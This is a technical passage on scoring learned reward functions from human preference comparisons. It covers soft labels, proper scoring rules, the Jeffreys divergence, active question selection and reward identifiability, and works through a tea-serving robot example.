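Many of these problems come from hard labels, which make certainty the ideal prediction for every query. The same difficulty arises in training reward models. In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out that a target probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap between the two responses, so training on such targets encourages overfitting. They replace the 1 with a soft label. To compute it, they multiply the difference between the two responses' quality ratings by a constant, which corresponds to beta, and apply the logistic function to the result.

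Kim and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They measured how well the trained models told better responses from worse ones on RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons. Soft labels raised the average score from 59.4 to 62.3 for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 73.0 to 75.6 for one with 7 billion. The labels were based on GPT-4's ratings of each response from 1 to 10, and Kim and colleagues chose the constant that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. The experiment doesn't show that the labels matched how often people would choose each response.

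Whether confidence deserves a higher score depends on how far people agree. Melo and colleagues defend the log-likelihood using a comparison on which all raters agree. A model that gives their choice a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1, and one that gives it 0.6 scores about −0.5, so the measure reflects the strength of the preference. This is right for unanimous raters. But if the raters split 60 to 40, the more cautious model is exactly right, and with soft labels it scores −0.67 against −0.98 for the confident one. With hard labels based on the majority, the confident model would still score higher, at −0.1 against −0.5.

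### Proper scoring rules

Statisticians call scores that reward honest probabilities proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the theory to weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier looked in 1950 for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% might announce a different number to get a better score. Suppose the score is the probability announced for whatever happens. An honest forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, but a forecast of 100% scores 0.70, so exaggerating improves the score. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores −0.76.

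A scoring rule S assigns a number S(P, y) to a forecast P when the outcome turns out to be y. Write S(P, Q) for its average when outcomes follow the distribution Q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Higher scores are better in this version. Waghmare and Ziegel use the opposite convention, under which lower scores are better and the inequality is reversed.

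The one-sided score with soft labels, $p\log\hat p+(1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$ per query, is strictly proper as a test of choice probabilities. Its slope with respect to the learned reward's probability $\hat p$ is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}=\frac{p-\hat p}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

The slope is positive while $\hat p$ is below p and negative once it is above, so the score has a single peak at $\hat p=p$. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, reach the same conclusion for any number of outcomes through the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and for two options it is

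$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)=p\log\frac{p}{\hat p}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The average score equals $-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$, where $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the true choices. The learned reward does not affect the entropy, so its score can rise only if the divergence falls.

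Since real answers act like soft labels when people follow the choice model, the usual one-sided test on held-back answers doesn't favour exaggeration.

### Why soft labels do not rescue the symmetrised score

It would be natural to expect that adding two proper scores gives another proper score. To see what happens, replace the hard labels in both directions with soft ones. Ellis and colleagues do not define this version, but it follows the same pattern as theirs. For one query with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ under the two rewards, the sum is

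$$-H(p_1)-H(p_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)-\mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,p_1)$$

The score now includes the entropy of the choice distribution under the learned reward. More confident predictions have lower entropy, so this term improves their score even where the probabilities are wrong.

On the kitchen queries, the true reward scores −3.06 against itself, while the same reward multiplied by 1.2 scores −2.93. The scaled reward is slightly worse at predicting choices made under the true reward, which lowers the score by 0.015. But choices made under the scaled reward are more decisive and so easier for the true reward to predict, which raises the score by 0.147. In general, for a small exaggeration, the two divergences grow with the square of the error, but the entropy falls in proportion to it. Some exaggeration therefore always raises the score, unless the true reward is equal for all the options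 within each query.

Soft labels at least limit the exaggeration. Among multiples of the true reward, the one roughly 1.7 times its size scores best, at about −2.81, and the triple-size reward scores −3.28, which is worse than the true reward's score. The jump in score between two nearly flat rewards also disappears, and both score −4.83.

### The Jeffreys divergence

The cure is to add the two entropies back. What remains, with its sign reversed, is the sum of the two Kullback-Leibler divergences, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Nielsen writes it as a sum over outcomes of the difference in probability times the logarithm of the ratio. For two options this gives

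$$J=(p_1-p_2)\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}+(p_2-p_1)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}=(p_1-p_2)\left(\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right)$$

The terms in the final bracket are log-odds, which under the Bradley-Terry model equal beta times the signed gap. The Jeffreys divergence for a query is therefore the product of beta, the difference between the two choice probabilities, and the difference between the two signed gaps. *Cumulant-free closed-form formulas for some common (dis)similarities* (Nielsen and Nock, 2020) gives the same product in a general form that covers many other families of distributions.

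Both factors are zero when the gaps match and have the same sign when they don't, so J is 0 when the probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The next table compares J with the two soft-label scores, again as totals over the three kitchen queries. For J, which is a divergence, lower is better.

| Learned reward for A, B, C | One-sided, soft | Symmetrised, soft | Jeffreys divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
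| 2, 1, 0 (true) | −1.53 | −3.06 | 0 |
| 2.4, 1.2, 0 | −1.54 | −2.93 | 0.03 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | −1.65 | −3.70 | 0.26 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −1.96 | −4.57 | 0.97 |
| 6, 3, 0 | −2.43 | −3.28 | 1.35 |
| 3, 3.2, −3 | −3.13 | −4.44 | 2.19 |
| 20, 19, 0 | −8.08 | −9.10 | 6.99 |

The Jeffreys divergence ranks the true reward first. It also ranks the tenth-size reward ahead of the spill-favouring one, whereas the symmetrised soft score wrongly reverses those two. It ranks the reward 20, 19, 0 last, behind a reward with the wrong favourite, because 20, 19, 0 gives probabilities that are far too extreme on two of the three queries. Anyone who cares only about the robot's best trajectory would object to that order. The half-size reward has a divergence of 0.26, whereas a distance that ignores scale would give it 0.

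Papers differ on the definition by a factor of two. *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures* (2014) uses half the sum of the two divergences, and proves the smallest value that is compatible with a given difference in probability. Doubled to match the definition above, the bound for two options is

$$J\ge 2\varepsilon\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\quad\text{where } \varepsilon=|p_1-p_2|$$

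If the divergence on a query is 0.04, for instance, the two choice probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. But a small difference in probabilities doesn't limit the divergence, since near 1 it can correspond to a huge difference between gaps. Nielsen and Nock note that J fails the triangle inequality, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. At beta 1, the divergence between gaps of 0 and 2 is 0.76, but the divergences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 0.38.

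A more practical difficulty is that the Jeffreys divergence requires the true probabilities, which a researcher has in a simulation but not with a real person. The one-sided score avoids this because its entropy term is the same for every learned reward and cancels when we compare two of them, and we can estimate the rest by averaging over recorded answers. Such comparisons are possible because of a property that Dawid and Musio state for every divergence derived from a proper scoring rule. The Jeffreys divergence lacks this property because its reverse half contains the logarithm of the true probabilities, which we can't recover from a single answer per query.

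No proper scoring rule produces the Jeffreys divergence. Gneiting and Raftery cite Leonard Savage's 1971 proof that a symmetric divergence between two-outcome forecasts can come from a proper scoring rule only if it is a linear function of $(p_1-p_2)^2$. The Jeffreys divergence is not such a function, because it is 0.04 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 but 0.25 for 0.89 and 0.99, although both pairs differ by 0.1.

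The squared difference does come from a proper rule, the Brier score, which is the squared error between the announced probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A researcher who wants a measure that is symmetric, proper and computable from people's answers could use it, but it would not settle which wrong reward is better. On the kitchen queries, the squared differences add up to 0.16 for the spill-favouring reward and 0.19 for the tenth-size one, so the Brier score ranks the reward with the wrong favourite higher, whereas the one-sided log score with soft labels ranks the other higher. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements are unavoidable. All strictly proper rules rank the true probabilities first, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of rule has to depend on which errors matter for the task.

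## Using the score to choose which questions to ask

Ellis and colleagues designed the symmetrised score for active learning, in which a system chooses each question based on the answers it already has. The score's bias towards exaggerated rewards does no harm in this use.

### Information gain

One answer to a two-option query carries at most one bit of information, so a system that asks at random can take up a lot of a person's time. The standard alternative in robotics is to ask the question whose answer should reveal the most about the reward's parameters, such as the weights on spilled tea and time taken. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, made the case for this rule, known as information gain or mutual information. For a question Q with possible answers q, the information gain is

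$$I = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[H(q \mid Q, R)\big]$$

H is the entropy in bits, and the average is taken over the posterior. $H(q \mid Q)$ measures how unsure the system is about the answer. The term subtracted from it measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the rewards they might have. So the best questions are ones the system can't predict but the person can answer easily.

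Suppose three reward functions are equally plausible for kitchen trajectories A, B and C. The first assigns them 2, 1 and 0, the second assigns 0, 1 and 2, and the third assigns all three the same reward. The system predicts a 50% chance of each answer to both "A or B" and "A or C". But a person with either of the first two reward functions would answer "A or C" more reliably, because the rewards differ by 2 instead of 1. The information gain is therefore 0.32 bits for "A or C" and 0.11 bits for "A or B".

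An earlier rule, volume removal, scores a question only by how unpredictable the answer is. Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing two identical trajectories is an optimal question under this rule, because the person is equally likely to choose either one, whatever their preferences. Options that differ can also be hard to tell apart, such as a robot reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

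The researchers compared the two rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks and with 12 people on a real robot. Participants answered 15 questions from each rule without knowing which rule had produced each one. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

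### Parameters that make no difference

Information gain counts uncertainty about every parameter, whether or not the parameter affects what the robot does. Ellis and colleagues object that developers care about the behaviour a reward produces, and that many different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so questions that distinguish between such parameters waste the person's time.

The objection builds on *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020), which compared 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car with a person's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the car's resulting path clustered around a few values, because many sets of weights led to the same path.

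Wilde and colleagues proposed a rule based on regret instead. The system finds two plausible rewards for which optimizing the wrong one would produce a much worse trajectory, and the person chooses between the best trajectory for each. In a navigation task with 19 weights, this rule found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With a rule based on information about the weights, the average path error was still about 0.15 after eight questions, where 0 means the best path. Neither rule learned the weights well. On a simpler driving task with four weights, the two rules did about equally well at finding a good path.

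Ellis and colleagues point out that the regret rule requires the system to find the best trajectory for any reward it considers, which is slow or unreliable for many robots. The rule is also designed only to find the best trajectory, whereas a developer may want a reward that can compare any two trajectories.

Ellis and colleagues focus on rewards that people teach in one setting and a robot uses in another. Suppose the kitchen robot learns in a home with a rug and will work in a home without one. The person may rate a fast delivery with a small spill 2 points above or below a slow, clean one, and crossing the rug 3 points above or below going around it. If the four combinations are equally likely and beta is 1, a question about the rug has an information gain of 0.72 bits and a question about speed has a gain of 0.47 bits. The system would ask about the rug, although the answer is useless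 in the new home.

### From an unknown reward to a sum over samples

The method of Ellis and colleagues lets the developer choose any measure f of how well two rewards align. Ideally, the system would ask the questions after which its posterior aligns best with the true reward $R^*$, so that the average of $f(R, R^*)$ over the posterior is as high as possible. But it can't compute this average, because it doesn't know $R^*$. Ellis and colleagues therefore replace the true reward with a second reward $R'$, drawn independently from the same posterior. With D for the answers so far, the goal becomes to maximise

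$$\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\sim P(\cdot\mid D)}\big[f(R,R')\big]$$

If all the plausible rewards agree with one another, and the true reward is one of them, they must agree with the true reward.

Ellis and colleagues justify the substitution by assuming that the best-aligned candidate predicts answers much as the true reward does, which is harder to defend with the hard-label score. The substitution doesn't need this assumption if the true reward is one of the candidates and the prior is right about how likely each one is. The posterior is then exactly the distribution of the true reward given the answers, so averaging over $R'$ gives the expected alignment with the true reward. The assumption matters when no candidate matches what the person wants, because all the plausible candidates may then share the same error, and comparing them with each other can't reveal it.

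Planning a whole series of questions would take too much computation, because each answer changes which question is best next. Like earlier researchers, Ellis and colleagues take a greedy approach, in which the system looks only one question ahead. For every question it could ask, it considers each possible answer, works out how well the posterior would align with itself after that answer, and averages over the answers:

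$$\arg\max_{Q}\;\sum_{q\in Q} P(q\mid Q,D)\;\mathbb{E}_{R,R'\sim P(\cdot\mid D,Q,q)}\big[f(R,R')\big]$$

Computing this directly would require a new posterior for every answer to every possible question. Bayes' rule avoids that by expressing the new posterior in terms of the current one:

$$P(R\mid D,Q,q)=\frac{P(R\mid D)\,P(q\mid Q,R)}{P(q\mid Q,D)}$$

Making this replacement for both R and $R'$ puts $P(q\mid Q,D)$ in the denominator twice. One copy cancels with the same factor in front of the average, and the other equals the average probability of the answer under the current posterior. The result is

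$$\arg\max_{Q}\;\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\big[P(q\mid Q,R)\,P(q\mid Q,R')\,f(R,R')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{R''}\big[P(q\mid Q,R'')\big]}$$

All the averages now run over the current posterior, so the system needs only one set of sampled rewards each time it chooses a question. It can compute f once for each pair of samples, because f doesn't depend on the question. For each possible answer, it then gives more weight to pairs in which both rewards make that answer likely.

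In the rug example, let f be the symmetrised log-likelihood and let the query set contain one query from the new home, a choice between the fast delivery and the slow one. The expected score starts at −2.25. Asking about the rug would not change it, but asking about speed would raise it to −1.09, so the system asks about speed.

Ellis and colleagues show that information gain fits the same formula if f is the logarithm of the posterior probability of R after the answer. The average of this quantity is the negative of the posterior's entropy, so maximising it means choosing the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the parameters. They admit that this stretches their notation. This f ignores $R'$ and changes with every answer, so it does not measure how well two rewards agree.

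### What drives the log-likelihood version

Two further results follow from these definitions, although Ellis and colleagues do not derive them. First, symmetrising the score does not change which questions are chosen. $R$ and $R'$ are independent draws from the same posterior, so the score of $R$ against $R'$ has the same average as the score of $R'$ against $R$. Adding the two directions therefore doubles every question's expected score and leaves the ranking of questions unchanged.

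The second result concerns exaggeration. The symmetrised score is the sum of each reward's confidence in its own choices, minus a penalty for each pair in the query set that the two rewards rank oppositely. The confidence of a reward, c(R), depends on that reward alone. One answer may shift the posterior towards more confident rewards, but the other answer then shifts it away from them. When we weight the answers by their probabilities, the shifts cancel exactly:

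$$\sum_{q\in Q} P(q\mid Q,D)\;\mathbb{E}\big[c(R)\mid D,Q,q\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c(R)\mid D\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same for every question, so confidence has no effect on which one the system asks. Only the penalty for opposite rankings is left. As a final measure, the score can favour a reward simply because its gaps are too wide, but no question can raise the expected score by making the candidates more confident on average. (Information gain also depends on only one reward at a time, but it does not cancel because its f changes with the answers.)

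This penalty, beta times the sum of the two gaps, works much like the regret rule. In Ellis and colleagues' version of that rule, the system looks for two plausible rewards with a large sum of gaps between their two best trajectories. The log-likelihood version adds up the same kind of loss over a whole query set, without requiring the system to find a best trajectory.

Selecting questions by log-likelihood therefore favors those that settle how the options in the query set rank. Once all the plausible rewards give the same ranking, every question has the same expected score, so Ellis and colleagues are right that further questions no longer help by this measure, even though the score never reaches 0. But the rewards may still differ in the size of the gaps between options. If the remaining kitchen rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 2, 1.9, 0, the score gives no reason to ask how bad a small spill is,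 although the answer determines whether the bold or the cautious policy is better. Soft labels would fix this, because the entropy terms would cancel just as the confidence terms do, leaving the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero only when the choice probabilities match.

Ellis and colleagues also show that looking one question ahead achieves at least about 63% of the improvement that the best possible plan would, if questions never lower the expected alignment and have diminishing returns. They do not show that the log-likelihood score meets these conditions, and it can fail the first condition. Suppose the query set has a single pair, and the posterior gives probability 50% to a gap of 0.1, 25% to a gap of 10 and 25% to a gap of −1. At beta 1, the expected penalty is 1.65. A question that reveals only whether the gap is 0.1 removes the penalty half the time and raises it to 5.5 the other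 half, for an average of 2.75. The system would avoid this question, even if it were a useful first step towards finding the right reward.

### Three experiments with simulated answers

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three experiments. In each, the system asked questions in one domain, and the researchers tested the learned rewards in another. They tried the log-likelihood, EPIC and the rho-projection as f, and also used all three to judge the results. EPIC is a distance that ignores some differences between rewards that can't affect the best policy. The rho-projection compares how likely each reward makes each trajectory in a set.

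The first experiment used synthetic trajectories with 15 numerical features and a reward that was a weighted sum of them. In the domain where the system asked questions, every feature followed a standard normal distribution. In the test domain, ten of the features were instead almost exactly −1 or 1, with equal probability. Over 50 runs with different true weights, the log-likelihood and rho-projection versions both beat information gain on both measures, and each did best on its own. (EPIC needs data about individual steps, which these trajectories lacked.)

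This supports the original objection less than it seems to. All 15 features keep a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1 in the test domain, so no weight becomes irrelevant there, and the advantage can't have come from skipping questions like the one about the rug. It more likely came from designing the new versions to learn rankings or choice probabilities rather than exact weights.

In the second experiment, the researchers simulated a robot arm that feeds a patient and has to learn where to hold the spoon, with 20 sampled goal positions. The questions showed a Sawyer arm, but the reward was meant for a Jaco arm. Over 100 runs, all three versions of the method beat information gain on all three measures. The log-likelihood results are more convincing here than in the other experiments because this reward, the negative of the spoon's distance from its goal, has a fixed scale.

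In the third experiment, the system asked which of two Reddit comments on the same post was better written. The questions used posts from r/askvet, a forum for questions about animal health, while the test comments came from r/askphilosophy. The reward was a weighted sum of 11 features, including sentiment, irony, several readability formulas and relevance to the post. The researchers drew 50 random sets of weights to represent different views of good writing. The log-likelihood and rho-projection versions again beat information gain on both measures.

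Surprisingly, the log-likelihood version also beat the rho-projection version on the rho-projection measure, though only after more than a few questions. Ellis and colleagues suggest that looking one question ahead may be a poor approximation here, or that some measures suit some domains better. Either way, the result counts against their advice to choose questions using the measure one wants to do well on. It also supports using the log-likelihood, since the rho-projection measure doesn't favour exaggerated rewards.

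The paper's introduction reports an improvement over information gain of up to 85% but does not specify the measure. The experiments did not include the regret rule, which inspired the work, or test how policies trained on the learned rewards behave.

A program generated all the answers from the Bradley-Terry model, even for the Reddit comments, which real people wrote. The true reward also always had the same form as the candidates. The stand-in for the true reward works best under these conditions, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people answer differently or care about something the features leave out.

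### What later work uses

Information gain remains the usual rule, even among people who worked on the method. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite the method in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, and three of them had worked on it. But they developed a new version of information gain to choose which trajectory to show a person, who then replies with a comment such as "move farther from the stove". Zhou and Biyik also use information gain. They tried two other rules, based on disagreement between sampled models and on the entropy of the predicted answer. Information gain was the only rule with which all five of their ways of tracking uncertainty did at least as well as they did with random questions.

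Convenience may be part of the reason. The log-likelihood version requires a query set that represents the setting where the reward will be used and a score for every pair of sampled rewards, while information gain requires neither.

Other researchers have found faults in information gain and fixed them differently. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a system needed 958 simulated answers to random questions before it mispredicted only 10% of test preferences. It needed 563 when questions were chosen by information gain, and 413 when they were chosen by a rule that combined information gain with the paper's own criterion. The combined rule also led to better predictions of close choices. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes a problem late in learning, when the most uncertain comparisons can be between trajectories with rewards near zero.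 The person then sees mediocre behaviour and concludes that the robot is not improving, even as its reward estimate gets more accurate.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports the principle behind the objection. It proposes two rules for learning from an expert's demonstrations, one for learning the reward and one for producing a good policy. In small grid worlds, each rule matched or beat earlier methods at its own goal.

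Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, still choose questions by information gain but change the prior. Their robot first learns from demonstrations and works out which features the person taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. The new prior keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, is flat for the neglected ones, and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones near zero. In simulation, this beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. With such a prior, a robot that knew the rug didn't matter would learn almost nothing by asking about it, so the question about speed would have the higher information gain.

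## Differences between rewards that the score counts or ignores

However a system picks its questions, the score of the reward it learns depends on both the reward and the person. A score of −0.60 per query could come from an excellent reward for a person who hesitates often, or from a poor reward for a person who rarely does. To tell these cases apart, we have to separate the two contributions.

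### How noise limits the score

The split of the soft-label score into entropy and divergence makes this possible. Averaged over n queries, with $p_i$ for the person's choice probability and $\hat p_i$ for the learned reward's prediction, the expected one-sided score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat r)\big]=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\hat p_i)$$

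The first sum depends only on the person and the queries, and it sets a ceiling that only a perfect reward reaches.

In the next table, three people share the true reward 2, 1, 0 for the kitchen trajectories but have different betas. The reversed reward is 0, 1, 2, and the predictions use each person's own beta.

| Beta | Score of the true reward (the ceiling) | Score of the reversed reward | Difference |
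|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.67 | −0.76 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.51 | −1.33 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −0.13 | −3.93 | 3.80 |

Raw scores therefore can't be compared across people. Suppose the system learns the reward 3, 3.2, 0 (with beta set to 1) for the person whose beta is 3. This reward is higher for a small spill than for a perfect delivery, yet it scores −0.35 on that person's answers, while a perfect reward for the person with beta 0.3 scores only −0.67.

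The highest achievable score also depends on the dataset. It is lower on a test set full of close calls than on one full of obvious choices, even if the same person answers both. If a method scores −0.62 on one dataset and −0.55 on another, the second may simply contain easier pairs.

Noise in the choices moves the log-likelihoods of both the true reward and the reversed reward in the table towards −0.69, the score of a coin flip. As the noise increases, the reversed reward's score rises from −3.93 to −0.76. The true reward's score falls from −0.13 to −0.67, because even perfect predictions of noisy choices are uncertain. Wilde and colleagues warn that noise has a large effect on the log-likelihood, and argue that its values are higher when answers on a slider are very noisy because it does not penalise inaccurate predictions heavily. This is right for bad rewards, but not for the true reward.

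Noise also makes good and bad rewards harder to tell apart. At beta 0.3, it takes nearly 90 test answers for the expected difference between the scores of the true and reversed rewards to reach twice its standard error. At beta 3, one answer is usually enough.

The ceiling doesn't affect the difference between two rewards' scores on the same answers, because the entropy cancels. Researchers can also estimate the ceiling by putting each query to many people. If they split 70 to 30, the entropy is 0.61, so the best possible score on that query is −0.61 and a reward that scores −0.63 is close to it. However, this entropy measures variation across the group, and each person might give the same answer every time.

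### Refitting beta before scoring

Doubling beta has the same effect on choices as doubling the rewards, so we can't tell from any number of answers whether a person has strong preferences and answers carelessly or has weak preferences and answers carefully. A learned reward can therefore have the right proportions and still score badly because its overall size doesn't match the noise in the test answers.

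A simple remedy is to refit beta before scoring. The researcher sets aside some validation answers, finds the positive number b that makes them most likely when it multiplies the learned reward, and then scores the rescaled reward on separate test answers:

$$S_{\text{refit}}(\hat r)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(c_i\mid Q_i,\hat b\,\hat r)$$

The next table shows the effect on the three kitchen queries when the true rewards are 2, 1 and 0, beta is 1, and the number of answers is unlimited.

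| Learned reward for A, B, C | Score before refitting | Score after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 (true) | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | −0.65 | −0.51 |
| 6, 3, 0 | −0.81 | −0.51 |
| 20, 19, 0 | −2.69 | −0.55 |
| 3, 3.2, −3 | −1.04 | −0.56 |

After refitting, every positive multiple of the true reward reaches the ceiling, so a correct reward can no longer score below a wrong one just because its scale is too small or too large. The number b must be positive, because a negative b would turn the reversed reward into the true one.

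Refitting b does not change the ratios between the gaps. The reward 20, 19, 0 still barely penalizes a small spill, and 3, 3.2, −3 still ranks the wrong outcome highest. Their refitted scores differ by only about 0.01, although only the second would make the robot spill tea on every trip. The noise ceiling also remains, so refitted scores for different people are no easier to compare. If the test answers come from both careful and careless people, a single value of b will be too low for the careful people and too high for the careless ones.

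### When each option has its own noise

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the noise in a choice depends only on the gap between the two options' rewards. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a reward model can therefore represent disagreement between annotators only by shrinking that gap. Annotators might split 55 to 45 because two answers are almost equally good, or because one answer delights about half of them and annoys the rest. A Bradley-Terry model learns the same small gap in both cases.

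They study a Gaussian alternative, in which each response has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that a person prefers the first of two responses is

$$P(1\text{ over }2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot determine both functions. Adding a constant to every mean leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number. A gap of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a probability of 0.84, and so does a gap of 5 with a combined standard deviation of 5.

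This extends the problem with beta. With few options, the ambiguity is even larger than these two changes suggest. The kitchen trajectories have three choice probabilities, but the Gaussian model has six numbers to fit, and fixing the overall level and scale still leaves four. A held-out prediction score cannot identify the right solution, because all the solutions predict the same choices.

Fang and colleagues resolve this with extra labels that record whether a single response clears a low bar and a high bar. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its mean must be 1, because it clears that bar half the time. Since it clears the low bar 84% of the time, that bar must be one standard deviation below the mean, so the standard deviation is 2.

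In the experiments, these labels came from other reward models or language-model judges. The method did better than the methods it was compared with on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. But the scale of the resulting rewards comes from the models that supplied the labels, so it doesn't show how strongly people feel.

### What a small divergence guarantees

If we know the ceiling, a score close to it does guarantee accurate predictions. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions can differ when the divergence between them is small. For one two-option query, with natural logarithms, it gives

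$$|p-\hat p|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)}$$

An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so if the average divergence over the query set is at most $e$, the predicted probabilities are off by at most $\sqrt{e/2}$ on average. An average divergence of 0.02 limits the average error to 0.10, and one of 0.005 limits it to 0.05. The refitted version of 20, 19, 0 has an average divergence of 0.042, which gives a bound of 0.14. Its actual average error is 0.12.

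A small average divergence also limits how often the learned reward misranks options. If a person picks one option at least 70% of the time but the learned reward ranks the other higher, the divergence on that query is at least 0.08. With an average divergence of 0.01, such mistakes make up at most about an eighth of the queries.

The guarantee covers only the average, so the error on a single query can be large. If the average divergence over 1,000 queries is 0.001, one query could account for all of it. The learned reward might give a probability of 0.37 to an option that the person always picks, and predict every other choice perfectly. The guarantee also doesn't cover comparisons missing from the query set.

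The ceiling is usually unknown as well. Entropy can't be negative, so from the score alone we know only that the average divergence is no larger than the score's distance from zero. For scores near −0.62, like those of Melo and colleagues on summaries of Reddit posts, this limits the average error to 0.56. That limit is useless because predicting 0.5 every time is never off by more than 0.5. If their annotators would split 70 to 30 on every pair, the divergence would be about 0.01 and the limit on the average error about 0.07.

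### Changes that choices cannot reveal

Some differences between rewards never affect the score, even with unlimited answers. The simplest is a constant added to every option in a query. In language modelling, annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add 50 points to every response to one prompt, and none to the responses to another, without changing any comparison. The model still picks the right response to each prompt, but its rewards cannot be used to tell which prompts got good responses. In the Reddit experiment of Ellis and colleagues, the system could only ask about comments on the same post, so it could not detect a constant added to every comment on a post.

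In robotics, the constant can depend on where the robot starts. It can also come from potential shaping, a way of adding rewards for progress without changing the best policy. Shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each situation s. When the robot moves from s to s′, its reward increases by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the tea robot gains a point for every metre it moves towards the table and loses a point for every metre it moves away. Every run from the kettle to the table then gets the same total bonus, whatever detours it includes. A run that ends elsewhere would get a different total, so the standard definition gives all final states a potential of zero.

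Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from people's choices, assuming that people follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known beta and answer unlimited queries. If people compare complete trajectories, their choices determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards of steps that the robot can never reach. The potential must be the same in every starting state, because a query may compare trajectories that start in different states.

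If people can compare any two fragments of a trajectory, their choices reveal even shaping. The bonus adds two points to a clip in which the robot walks two metres towards the table and none to a clip in which it stands still, so it changes how the two clips compare. Only the rewards of impossible steps can still differ without affecting any comparison. This result assumes that fragments can have any length, including zero, so comparisons also reveal a constant added to every step. Real queries usually compare clips of the same length, in which case such a constant cancels.

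A prediction score on short clips can therefore count a difference between rewards that affects neither the best policy nor a score for complete runs.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

The best policy is much less sensitive to the reward than choice probabilities are. Skalse and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same under any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation. The table lists some changes to the reward that affect the score and the best policy differently.

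| Change to the reward | Expected score | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant for each prompt or start state | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping, with complete runs from one start | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping, with short clips | Can change | Same |
| Multiplying all rewards by a positive number | Changes | Same |
| Distorting the gaps but keeping the order of trajectories | Changes | Same if outcomes are certain |
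| Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action | Can change | Same unless the odds change |

Refitting beta removes the effect of multiplying the rewards by a positive constant, but not the effect of changing the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The score should count that change because it can alter which policy ranks higher when outcomes are uncertain. For example, rewards of 20, 19 and 0 wrongly rank the cautious policy above the bold one.

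As an example of the last row, suppose hurrying spills the tea one time in five. The true reward gives a hurried delivery 1 point if it is clean and −4 if it spills, for an average of 0. A learned reward gives a hurried delivery 0 whether or not it spills. If a slow delivery is worth 0.5 under both rewards, going slowly is the best policy under both. But at beta 1, a person comparing a clean hurried run with a spilled one would pick the clean one 99% of the time, while the learned reward predicts 50%. This lowers the score, even though the difference doesn't affect how the robot should behave.

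If the robot gets a steadier arm and spills only one time in twenty, hurrying is worth 0.75 under the true reward but still 0 under the learned one. The learned reward then leads to the wrong policy, although its difference from the true reward was harmless with the old arm.

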